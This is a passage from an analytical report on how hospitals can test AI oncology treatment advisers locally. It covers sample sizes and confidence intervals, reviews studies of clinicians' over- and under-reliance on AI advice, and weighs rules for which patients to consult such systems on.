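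GPT-4o and a smaller version of it were each tested with four kinds of instructions. On the 60 partially supported cases, none of the eight combinations of model and instructions chose the right label more than 17% of the time. With a detailed checklist, GPT-4o approved 31 of the 60 drugs outright and rejected the other 29. These are older models, but the weakness matters for frail patients, for whom the useful answer is often a qualified yes.

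Two oncologists then labeled 50 of the cases without seeing the reference labels. One matched the reference on all 50 and the other on 34. A system that reproduced every reference label would therefore have scored 100% against the first oncologist's labels and 68% against the second's.

The second oncologist was not being careless. Seven of the 16 disagreements arose because the case left out the patient's fitness or earlier treatment. The first oncologist followed the written definitions and asked for the missing facts, while the second thought the mutation was enough to go on. Three more concerned crizotinib, an approved drug for one rare mutation, and whether approval was enough when a better drug might exist. The two hardly differed over plainly bad advice: the second oncologist recognized 19 of the 20 unsupported drugs. Hospitals can thus expect graders to agree fairly well on which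 plans are unacceptable and less well on which are best. (The researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases, so disagreement in ordinary practice may be lower.)

### A starting point for each cancer

Until a hospital has tested a system on its own patients, it can use the levels of trust below, which the published results roughly support. "Moderate" means the advice is a useful check on a specialist's plan. "Low" means the system may find options or papers, but its ranking of treatments deserves little weight.

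| Cancer and decision | Starting trust | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Early hormone-positive breast cancer, chemotherapy or not | Moderate | Only with the Oncotype DX result |
| Complete breast cancer plan | Low | Any stage |
| Colorectal cancer, initial plan | Moderate | Only a system that has passed a blinded test |
| EGFR-mutated stage IV lung cancer, first-line | Moderate | A tool that draws on current guidelines |
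| EGFR-mutated stage IV lung cancer, second-line | Low | |
| Nasopharyngeal cancer, treatment | Moderate | A high-scoring model, with the stage entered by specialists |
| Stomach cancer, second-line | Low | No study above set out to measure it |

The last row covers the 71-year-old man whose oncologist and adviser disagreed.

### How to test a system locally

A hospital can replace these starting points with its own figures.

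1. Divide patients by cancer, stage and line of treatment, and decide in advance what result would earn each level of trust. A committee that sets the bar after seeing the scores will be tempted to set it just below them.

2. Draw a random sample of recent cases from each group. Give the system only what the clinicians knew on the day they decided, and keep the cases with incomplete records or for which the system gives no answer.

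3. Use the same version of the system and the same style of question that staff will use. In the nasopharyngeal study, vague requests made all 30 models' decisions worse. Detailed checklists improved the decisions but brought more unsupported statements and safety lapses.

4. Put the system's plan and the clinicians' plan into the same format, remove anything that gives away the author, and shuffle them. Asking graders to guess which plan came from the machine will show whether this worked. Include cases where the two plans are identical, because both may be wrong. The Bangkok panel that judged Watson skipped those.

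5. Have two specialists grade every plan separately, preferably with one from another hospital. They should record whether the plan is acceptable and, as a separate question, how much harm it could do. They should not grade whether it matches what the patient received. Written rules for missing information and for approved but second-best drugs will prevent many of the disputes that Ashrafi and colleagues found.

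6. Calculate the share of acceptable plans with an interval around it, and do the same for the clinicians' plans. The Bangkok panel rejected 47 of the clinicians' own 313 treatments (15%), so perfection is the wrong comparison.

7. Repeat the test after every model update. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 16% of the guideline questions correctly, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered 23%. The new version committed to a treatment prematurely 173 times, up from 48. If the hospital keeps its cases and grades, the specialists need to grade only the plans that have changed, plus some new cases. This is in addition to monitoring the system in everyday use.

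The main demand is on specialists' time. The oncologist who checked the ten breast cancer plans claim by claim spent almost 16 hours on them. If two specialists each graded two plans for each of 50 cases, they would do 200 gradings, which would take more than 300 hours at that pace. If they judged only acceptability and harm, each grading might take ten minutes, for a total of about 33 hours.

### How many cases are enough

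Suppose the graders accept 45 of 50 plans. The observed rate is 90%, but another 50 patients would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\;z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 45 of 50 cases, *p* is 0.9 and *z*²/*n* is 0.0768. The top of the fraction is 0.9384 plus or minus 0.0916, and the bottom is 1.0768. Dividing gives 0.786 and 0.957, or about 79% to 96%.

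| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 43 | 42% | 28–57% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79–96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–93% |

The first row shows Watson's agreement with doctors on stage IV stomach cancer, which could have been anywhere from poor to middling. The other three rows all have an observed rate of 90%, but they justify different decisions. If a hospital requires the lower end of the interval to reach 85%, only the system with 180 of 200 qualifies.

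The calculation also shows that the EGFR study can establish little. If a system got five of six first-line cases right, its interval would be 44% to 97%. If it got three of six second-line cases right, the interval would be 19% to 81%, which overlaps heavily with the first.

A simpler textbook formula leaves out the *z*² terms and is unreliable near 0% and 100%. After 50 acceptable plans out of 50, it would put the true rate at exactly 100%, while Wilson's formula gives a range of 93% to 100%. Zhang, Li and colleagues chose Wilson's for this reason. The choice matters most when measuring harm, which hospitals hope is rare. If no plan in 50 is seriously harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, or one patient in 14. After 200 cases without serious harm, the upper limit falls to about 2%.

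The interval accounts only for chance in which patients were sampled, not for biased sampling or graders who apply different standards. The two lung cancer oncologists differed by 32 points on the same 50 cases, so a hospital should calculate each grader's rate separately before combining them. A hospital that tests many groups should also expect about one in twenty of its 95% intervals to miss the true rate.

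### Rare cancers

A hospital with five patients a year in a group would need ten years to collect 50 cases, and it would be using a different model long before then. Even if all of the first ten plans were acceptable, the confidence interval would run from 72% to 100%. With a perfect score, it would take 35 cases for the lower end to reach 90%.

Hospitals can pool their cases of a rare cancer if they use the same version of the system and the same grading rules. A single hospital could instead group related cancers, but the score would then describe the whole group, and good results on the more common ones could hide failures on the rarest. If neither is practical, trust in the system for a rare cancer should be low, however well it does on common ones, even though doctors are most likely to want help with rare cancers.

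### A model's stated confidence

A hospital with few cases could ask the model to rate its confidence in each answer. Whether that helps depends on two properties. *Calibration* means that stated confidence matches the success rate, so answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Discrimination* means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the hospital decide which plans to check.

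Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, tested the stated confidence of two small models that answer questions about medical images. This is mostly evidence about diagnosis, and larger models may behave differently. On the hardest set of questions, MedGemma, one of the two, was right 24% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by about 66 percentage points on average. Extra training cut that error to 18 points. Even then, when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence only 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. On the easiest set, the same training raised that figure from 63% to 93%.

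If the same is true of treatment advice, a model's stated confidence will be most informative for common cancers that it already handles well, and least informative for rare or later-line cases, where hospitals most need a warning.

A hospital can check this during its local test by recording the model's confidence in each plan before anyone grades it. Suppose that, of the 50 plans, the model was highly confident in 30 and graders accepted 29 of them, while they accepted 16 of the other 20. The acceptance rates of 97% and 80% suggest that confidence might be a useful signal, but their intervals overlap (83% to 99% and 58% to 92%). The hospital would need more cases before it let high-confidence plans skip a specialist's check.

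## How clinicians respond to right and wrong advice

An AI adviser that does well in a hospital's test can still leave patients worse off, because clinicians may ignore its good advice and follow its bad advice. A test of the software alone doesn't measure how clinicians respond to its advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Aviation researchers described it first, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The opposite error, usually called algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it came from a machine. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians make both errors. The overall share of advice they follow therefore reveals little, and a hospital needs to measure separately how often they follow wrong advice and how often they reject good advice.

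*Relative AI reliance* measures how often clinicians switched to the right answer when they were initially wrong and the system was right. *Relative self-reliance* measures how often they kept the right answer when they were initially right and the system was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. A clinician who always followed the system would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

| Clinician's first answer | System right | System wrong |
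|---|---|---|
| Right | Both right: keep the answer | Keep the answer (relative self-reliance is the share who do) |
| Wrong | Switch (relative AI reliance is the share who do) | Both wrong: a false confirmation if the answers match |

Most of the evidence below comes from diagnosis or exam questions. Few experiments have looked at how clinicians choose treatments with AI advice.

### The CORA study

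Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates in 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. They built CORA, a retrieval system that cites its sources, on Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, mostly on diagnosis and treatment. The physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. After marking whether each passage supported CORA's answer, the physician kept or changed the first answer. The invitation did not mention that CORA would be wrong on some questions.

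The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

CORA was right in 171 of the 215 decisions where the physician was wrong at first, and the physician switched in 110 of those 171 (a relative AI reliance of 64.3%). CORA was wrong in 48 of the 521 decisions where the physician was right at first, and the physician held firm in 31 of those 48 (a relative self-reliance of 64.6%, 95% interval 51% to 78%). In the 44 decisions where both were wrong, no physician found the right answer on the second try.

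The physicians clearly used some judgment, but it did not make them more accurate than the software. These counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so a physician who copied every answer would have been right more often than the average physician was.

Some of the 11.8-point gain may have come from looking at each question twice, because no comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA. Chanda and colleagues also used only questions for which CORA's search had found evidence that the software rated as sufficient. These were fewer than half of the dermatology questions they had collected, and doctors in a hospital will also ask the kinds of questions that were left out.

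### When a citation seems to support the advice

The physicians' behavior depended heavily on whether they thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

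With apparent support, physicians abandoned their own answer 77% of the time when CORA was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong, so they barely distinguished right advice from wrong. Without that support, the figures were 34% and 8%. Physicians were much more discerning but rejected two-thirds of CORA's corrections.

This doesn't mean that a hospital should hide the citations. There were 93 corrections and 15 losses among decisions with apparent support, and 17 corrections and 2 losses among the rest. Apparent support was a fairly good sign that an answer was right, because CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the physicians who rated them saw a supporting citation, and 65.8% when they did not. The trouble came in the minority of cases where an answer appeared to be supported but was wrong.

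The two groups of decisions made after wrong advice contain only 23 and 25 decisions. Their 95% intervals, 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%, do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but its true size could be very different. The result is also an association, because the study did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already half persuaded by it may have judged its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with sound citations, merely relevant ones, or none.

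As with Watson's taxane citations, the clue can be false because the cited study covers different patients. For the 71-year-old man with stage IV stomach cancer, a trial in which two drugs outperformed one would seem to support the adviser's combination. But it would be weak evidence for him if it had excluded people who get breathless on the stairs, as he does. His oncologist would have to check the trial's entry criteria, because the sentence the software quotes will probably be about survival.

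Other studies of citations in cancer care have measured opinion more than behavior. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a system that shows the source text beside its answers. They rated UroBot's recommendations correct 73% of the time, against 50% for ChatGPT, and found its sources easier to verify. In a randomized trial of 356 clinicians by Adams, Marx and colleagues, splitting a treatment recommendation into single claims, each linked to a guideline, raised the share who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. More trust is useful only when the recommendation is correct, so a hospital that buys a product because of such figures should ask the seller how often clinicians trusted incorrect recommendations.

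### The net gain per case

One can estimate how much an AI system helps by combining accuracy with the two reliance rates, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Let *p* be the clinician's accuracy without the system, *a* the chance that the system is right when the clinician is wrong, and *b* the chance that the system is wrong when the clinician is right.

A correction requires three things: the clinician starts out wrong (1 − *p*), the system is right (*a*), and the clinician switches (RAIR). A loss requires the clinician to start out right (*p*), the system to be wrong (*b*), and the clinician to give way (1 − RSR). The net gain is the first product minus the second:

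$$(1-p)\cdot a\cdot \text{RAIR}\;-\;p\cdot b\cdot(1-\text{RSR})$$

In the CORA study, *p* was 521/736, or 0.708, *a* was 171/215, or 0.795, and *b* was 48/521, or 0.092. Corrections equal 0.292 × 0.795 × 0.643 = 0.149, and losses equal 0.708 × 0.092 × 0.354 = 0.023. The predicted gain is 12.6 points, but the physicians gained 11.8.

The difference comes from six decisions. Physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, 17 of them among the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. In the other six, CORA agreed with the physician's right answer, but the physician changed it anyway. Chanda and colleagues don't explain these changes, which could result from a misclick or from a weak citation that made a physician doubt a correct answer. The formula assumes that nobody abandons an answer the system agrees with, so it slightly overstates the benefit.

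The formula also shows how an accurate adviser can do harm. Suppose a specialist is right 95% of the time. The adviser is right on 60% of the cases she gets wrong and wrong on 10% of the cases she gets right, which makes it 88.5% accurate overall, slightly better than CORA. If she has the same reliance rates as the dermatology physicians, she gains 1.9 points from corrections and loses 3.4 from bad advice. She would do better without it. The same adviser could be a real help to a generalist who is right 70% of the time. (A clinician's own accuracy can also fall over the years if reliance on the software erodes skill.)

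A hospital can more simply count the disagreements in which exactly one side is right. At CORA's reliance rates, the adviser helps only if it is right in more than about 36% of them. In the Bangkok comparison, Watson had the better option in 19 of 66 such cases, or 29%. Clinicians who behaved like the dermatology physicians would have adopted about 12 of those 19 better options and about 17 of Watson's 47 worse ones. On balance, about three more of the 126 patients with breast cancer would have received the better option, and about four fewer of the 88 with lung cancer. Nobody knows whether oncologists share those reliance rates, so these numbers are only an illustration.

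### Choosing treatments for myeloma

Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments, "red" and "blue", for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Half the physicians were internal medicine residents, and only three were senior specialists. Each physician first saw results from a simulated clinical trial, which always favored red. They then saw a simulated AI model's predictions for that patient, followed by information about the model's quality, including whether it was trained on data from similar patients.

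In one scenario, the patient had kidney disease and was too frail to have qualified for the trial. The model predicted no survival benefit from red, and 23 physicians switched to blue. They then learned that the model's training data had not included patients like this one. Their confidence dropped, but only three changed their choice again.

The warning had more effect in a similar scenario in which the model also predicted worse side effects from blue. In that scenario, nine physicians changed their choice after reading the warning. A warning may work better when the clinician already has another reason for doubt. One physician in a follow-up interview even found the warning reassuring, because the model was "being honest about it".

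Neither treatment was objectively right in this study, so it can't provide the two reliance rates. Switching to the model's choice may have been sensible when the model had trained on similar patients and the trial had not included any. But most physicians switched before they knew anything about the model's quality, which is harder to defend. When asked to describe one of the checks they later saw, which tested whether the model could reproduce a trial's results, 20 of the 32 were unsure or got it wrong.

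Good treatment advice can help, though. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2025 randomized trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than physicians without it. The physicians using GPT-4 took longer, and they did not clearly outscore GPT-4 alone.

Physicians had made poor use of good advice in an earlier study. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

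### Explanations and ranked lists

An explanation could give a clinician something to check, or it could make a wrong answer more persuasive. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment in which 101 American radiologists were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 advice: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions.

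Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. The gains from seeing a single diagnosis (5.0 points) or a list of diagnoses (2.5 points) were too small to distinguish from chance.

Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not with the single diagnosis. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 80% of the time with the list, 30.6% with the single diagnosis and 30.4% with the reasoning. The reasoning did seem to make them more willing to accept right answers. Part of its advantage also came from GPT-4's own accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't.

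The list result should worry buyers of treatment advisers, which often return ranked lists. A list of five may look complete, so clinicians stop thinking of other options. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases with the list, and its answer was wrong in only four with the reasoning, so a few unusually convincing errors could account for much of the gap.

In other experiments, richer displays have mostly made people more likely to follow the AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more detailed display raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 43.8% to 35.4%. Because the advice was right three times out of four, the gain outweighed the loss on average, but participants were no better at spotting errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted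 Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did.

### When researchers plant errors

The clearest way to measure automation bias is to give clinicians wrong advice on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results of an older experiment that did this with 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The supposed AI was right on the first ten images, which built up its credibility, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5%, among the most experienced.

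Researchers in Pakistan ran a similar test with language models in 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each worked through six diagnostic cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

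Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each. Looking at the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

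Evidence from real clinics may be less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients the chatbot had interviewed, and did little better than chance. The specialists were evidently not copying its assessments wholesale. But the result would look the same if they had ignored the chatbot, and an intake interview puts less pressure on a doctor than a specific treatment recommendation.

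### What reduces the harm

*Training.* AHRQ, the American healthcare quality agency, advises hospitals to teach staff when to rely on an AI tool, when to question it and how to step in. That is reasonable advice, but the physicians in the Pakistani trial had already had 20 hours of similar training, and it was plainly not enough. It may have helped somewhat, but everyone in the trial took the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with.

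*Error rates and case-by-case warnings.* This combination has the best evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomized 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families, and displayed it as a number and a traffic light. Three of the six cases again contained planted errors.

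The physicians who saw both additions, the benchmark score and the traffic light, scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two together, so either might account for most of the gain. One reason to favor the traffic light is that a benchmark score is the same for every patient, so it can't identify the three bad recommendations.

A hospital could build such a light from models it already has. It might work less well than in the trial, where researchers inserted the errors, because other models may catch an inserted error more easily than one they are prone to make themselves. If all the models lack the same information, such as the results of a trial published last month, the light could be green for bad advice. Before relying on the light, a hospital should use its own graded cases to check how often it is green when the plan is unacceptable.

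According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedged wording made people accept less of an AI system's advice without making them more accurate, so they were presumably rejecting good advice along with bad. In an experiment the same paper describes, people followed high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A low-confidence flag is useful only if someone can do better than the software, for instance by ordering a missing test or calling a colleague who treats the patient's type of cancer every week.

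*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which people relied less on bad AI advice when they had to engage with its explanation before deciding. None of the physician trials above compared a forced pause like this with no pause. The CORA study did include one, requiring physicians to commit to an answer and then judge every citation before they could revise it. They still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. A forced check will probably need a more specific question than whether the source supports the advice, such as whether this patient could have enrolled in the cited trial.

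## Which patients to consult the system on, and at what point

A hospital can consult the system on every patient, or it can limit use to cancers on which it has tested the system, to hard or rare cases, to patients for whom no specialist is available, or to cases where the system's confidence is high. These rules often conflict. A hospital that saves the system for hard cases would consult it about the 71-year-old man with stage IV stomach cancer, but one that keeps to well-tested cancers would not, because there is so little evidence on second-line treatment of stomach cancer.

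### The value depends on who is asking

At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen for a 73-year-old with lung cancer that the oncologists had already chosen. One of them said in an article published by Scientific American that the supporting papers Watson supplied made him more confident, but that he had learned nothing new from the system. At UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, where the doctors followed nearly all of Watson's suggestions, patients would otherwise have depended on the judgment of a generalist with little or no cancer training. Nan Chen, whose company owned most of the hospital, called the system incredibly beneficial there. His claim is plausible, though he had an obvious interest in making it and the article gives no figures on how the patients fared.

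The 88-patient breast cancer study by McNamara and colleagues compared experts with non-experts. The three breast specialists chose a treatment Watson rated acceptable 89.7% of the time without its help and 88.5% with it. For the ten oncologists from other fields, the rate rose from 75.5% to 95.3% with Watson's help.

Some of that rise may not have been an improvement. With Watson's help, the non-specialists chose a treatment it advised against in 4.7% of cases, compared with 11.5% for the specialists, so they probably followed Watson in some cases where a specialist would have refused. For an 85-year-old woman with cancer in at least five lymph nodes, Watson recommended hormone treatment, while all three specialists chose chemotherapy. Several of the paper's authors worked for IBM or for Cota, which supplied part of the software.

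Specialists can also change their decisions a good deal. Oehring and colleagues list a study of OncoDoc2, an older program based on guidelines, in which breast tumor boards' decisions matched the program's advice 72.9% of the time when they didn't use it and 93.4% when they did. The closer match is an improvement only for patients whom the guidelines suit.

The net-gain formula shows how much the benefit of advice depends on who uses it. Suppose a generalist chooses the right treatment for 60% of patients and a specialist for 90%, and both respond to advice as the CORA physicians did (RAIR 64.3%, RSR 64.6%). A strong adviser, roughly like CORA, is right on 80% of the cases the clinician gets wrong and wrong on 9% of the cases the clinician gets right. For a weak adviser, both figures are 40%.

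| | Generalist, right 60% of the time | Specialist, right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adviser | Gains about 19 points | Gains about 2 points |
| Weak adviser | Gains about 2 points | Loses about 10 points |

With the strong adviser, the generalist gains 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.643 = 0.206 from corrections and loses 0.6 × 0.09 × 0.354 = 0.019 to bad advice. With the weak adviser, the specialist gains 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.643 = 0.026 and loses 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.354 = 0.127. At these reliance rates, the strong adviser helps anyone who is right less than about 94% of the time, while the weak one helps only those below about 64%.

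The table probably overstates how much the strong adviser helps the specialist. It assumes that the adviser does equally well on both clinicians' mistakes, but a specialist's mistakes are mostly on harder cases. Based on the generalist's numbers, the strong adviser is right for about 87% of all patients. If it is equally accurate when the specialist sees the same patients, and still contradicts 9% of her right answers, it can be right on only 47% of the cases she gets wrong, and her gain shrinks to almost nothing. However, she may resist wrong advice better than the dermatology physicians did, which would reduce her loss with the weak adviser.

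### Choosing the patients

Consulting the system on **every patient** can catch mistakes nobody suspected, and it covers the many patients whose cases never reach a tumor board. But it also exposes specialists to weak advice and adds work. Modi (2026) argues in *When AI Becomes Extra Work* that clinicians who get AI recommendations must check them, acknowledge them and often explain why they disagree, even when the right decision was already clear. Modi cites a study in which clinicians who received more alerts reported more exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate. Most of that evidence concerns unrequested alerts during a shift, so advice that a board reads once a week should be less of a burden.

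A hospital that consults the system only on cancers it has been tested on has some idea how often the advice is wrong. But this rule excludes patients with rare cancers and those on later lines of treatment, whose doctors most want help. Those doctors may well ask a language model on their own phones instead, so the hospital should tell them what they may still use AI for in untested groups, such as finding clinical trials.

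**A hospital could consult the system only on hard or rare cases.** The best evidence for this rule comes from diagnosis. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called PULSE on 82 difficult hormone-disorder cases. PULSE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, compared with 66% for a senior specialist, 35% for junior specialists and 23% for residents. For diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, the junior specialists' accuracy fell to 26%. After seeing PULSE's output, five of them each scored between 47% and 50% on those cases.

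Huang and colleagues conclude that rarity affected PULSE less than it affected the doctors, but their evidence is weak. With each step toward rarer diseases, the odds of a right answer fell by 31% for the junior specialists and 22% for PULSE. PULSE's decline was not statistically significant, but it gave only one answer per case, so the test could easily have missed a real decline.

The rule also requires clinicians to recognize hard cases. The senior specialist in the study spent more time on harder cases, but among residents the link between difficulty and time was weak enough that it could be due to chance. So the doctors who most need help may be the least likely to ask for it. A hospital can address this by listing in advance what should trigger use of the system, such as a third-line treatment, a rare tumor type or a split vote on the board.

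Clinicians choose treatments less accurately on hard cases, but if the system's accuracy falls further than theirs, consulting it on those cases does harm. In the study of published colorectal cases, the best model matched the treating doctors' choice only 34% of the time.

The table most strongly supports **consulting the system only where specialists are scarce**. This rule need not be limited to remote hospitals. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026), which proposes software that decides case by case whether a clinician should see the AI's advice, points out that the clinicians on duty at night and on weekends may not belong to the right specialty. The rule's weakness is that nobody on the spot can recognize bad advice, so it is much safer when a generalist can phone a cancer specialist about the doubtful cases.

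One rule is to **use the system's advice only when its confidence is high** and leave other cases to people. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, tested this on records of children with epilepsy in Uganda. They measured confidence by running the model with several versions of its instructions and checking how far its prescriptions agreed, rather than by asking it how sure it was. The system matched the treating physicians' prescriptions 95% of the time in the half of cases with the highest confidence, and 99% of the time in the top quarter. Specialists could then concentrate on the rest. The records came from centers that already had specialist neurologists, so the rule still needs a trial in clinics that have none.

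A model's stated confidence is a poorer guide. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) reviews research in which stated confidence was often too high and only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Senoglu and colleagues found with medical images that it can fail to distinguish them at all on the hardest questions.

Even a nearly perfect filter can cause problems. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, which pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause alone or together, and asked them which of three treatments each patient needed. On the decisions where nearly all the AI's predictions were wrong, clinicians without AI were right 62% of the time, and those who saw the predictions 50%.

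When the software replaced those predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician, accuracy partly recovered, but clinicians withheld needed treatment more often than they did without AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction to mean that there was nothing to treat, although all had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The researchers had also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, which no hospital can do. A message explaining why the prediction was hidden might do less harm, but the study did not test one.

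Often the system should ask for a missing test result rather than answer or stay silent. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) treats asking as a separate option and warns that needless deferral can delay care. The paper used only invented cases.

For most hospitals, a combination of rules will probably work better than any single one. In cancer groups where the system has passed a local test, clinicians who do not specialize in that cancer should consult it routinely, including at night and for patients the board will not discuss. Specialists can consult it when they choose. In groups where trust in the system is low, everyone should use it only to find papers and overlooked options. These rules do not apply to patients who refuse AI involvement.

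### Patients unlike those in the test data

The hospitals that stand to gain most from an adviser often have patients who differ most from those in its training data. Watson's training cases came from Memorial Sloan Kettering, whose patients were generally affluent. Pilar Ossorio, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, told reporters that the system would therefore learn biases of race, gender and class and make them harder to see. In Uganda, neurologists who reviewed a general-purpose model's reasoning found that its errors came from Western prescribing habits that didn't fit local practice. Rajesh and colleagues reduced those errors by having the model learn from the records of 50 local patients, which suggests that a system can be adapted without a huge amount of data. But they measured success by agreement with local doctors, so the model would also have learned any bad local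 habits.

A good overall score can hide poor advice for a minority of patients. Suppose graders accept 180 of a hospital's 200 test plans (90%), but only 12 of the 20 plans for patients over 80 (60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 78%). Letting the model abstain when its confidence is low can make this worse. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which a model's stated confidence looked accurate overall but was unreliable for less common conditions, so abstention harmed the patients who had them.

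Excluding such patients is not always fair. The 82-year-old loses little by being excluded if a specialist will see them anyway, but if the alternative is a generalist working alone, exclusion may deny them the better of two imperfect options. The hospital should compare the advice with the care the patient would otherwise get, and give patients from poorly tested groups priority for a specialist's time. It should also tell clinicians about the gap before they see the advice. In the myeloma study, most physicians who learned afterward that the model had not been trained on similar patients still kept the treatment it had chosen.

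### Before or after the clinician's own plan

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to see a GPT-4 system's opinion either before or after forming their own. The physicians worked through up to six written cases, giving diagnoses, evidence and next steps. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw it. The AI alone averaged 87%.

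The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the researchers designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts closest to a treatment decision, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

That seems to favor asking the system first, but physicians mostly benefited from its influence because it was usually right and the researchers planted no errors. The same influence from a system that was often wrong would do harm.

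The second-opinion group was also at a disadvantage because its members pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyze the case independently, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time in the second-opinion group and 3% of the time in the other group. Many physicians were therefore getting an opinion that partly repeated their own. The trial did not test the arrangement a hospital would most like to know about, in which physicians write a plan first and don't show it to the system.

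The CORA study showed that clinicians who write a plan first don't always stick to it. In the PULSE study, five junior specialists who diagnosed each case alone before seeing the advice ended up agreeing closely with it (correlations of 0.72 to 0.88). Six other doctors who used PULSE from the start agreed with it less (0.29 to 0.75) and were about as accurate. Huang and colleagues did not report assigning doctors to the two groups at random, and with so few people, the gap may be due to differences between the doctors themselves.

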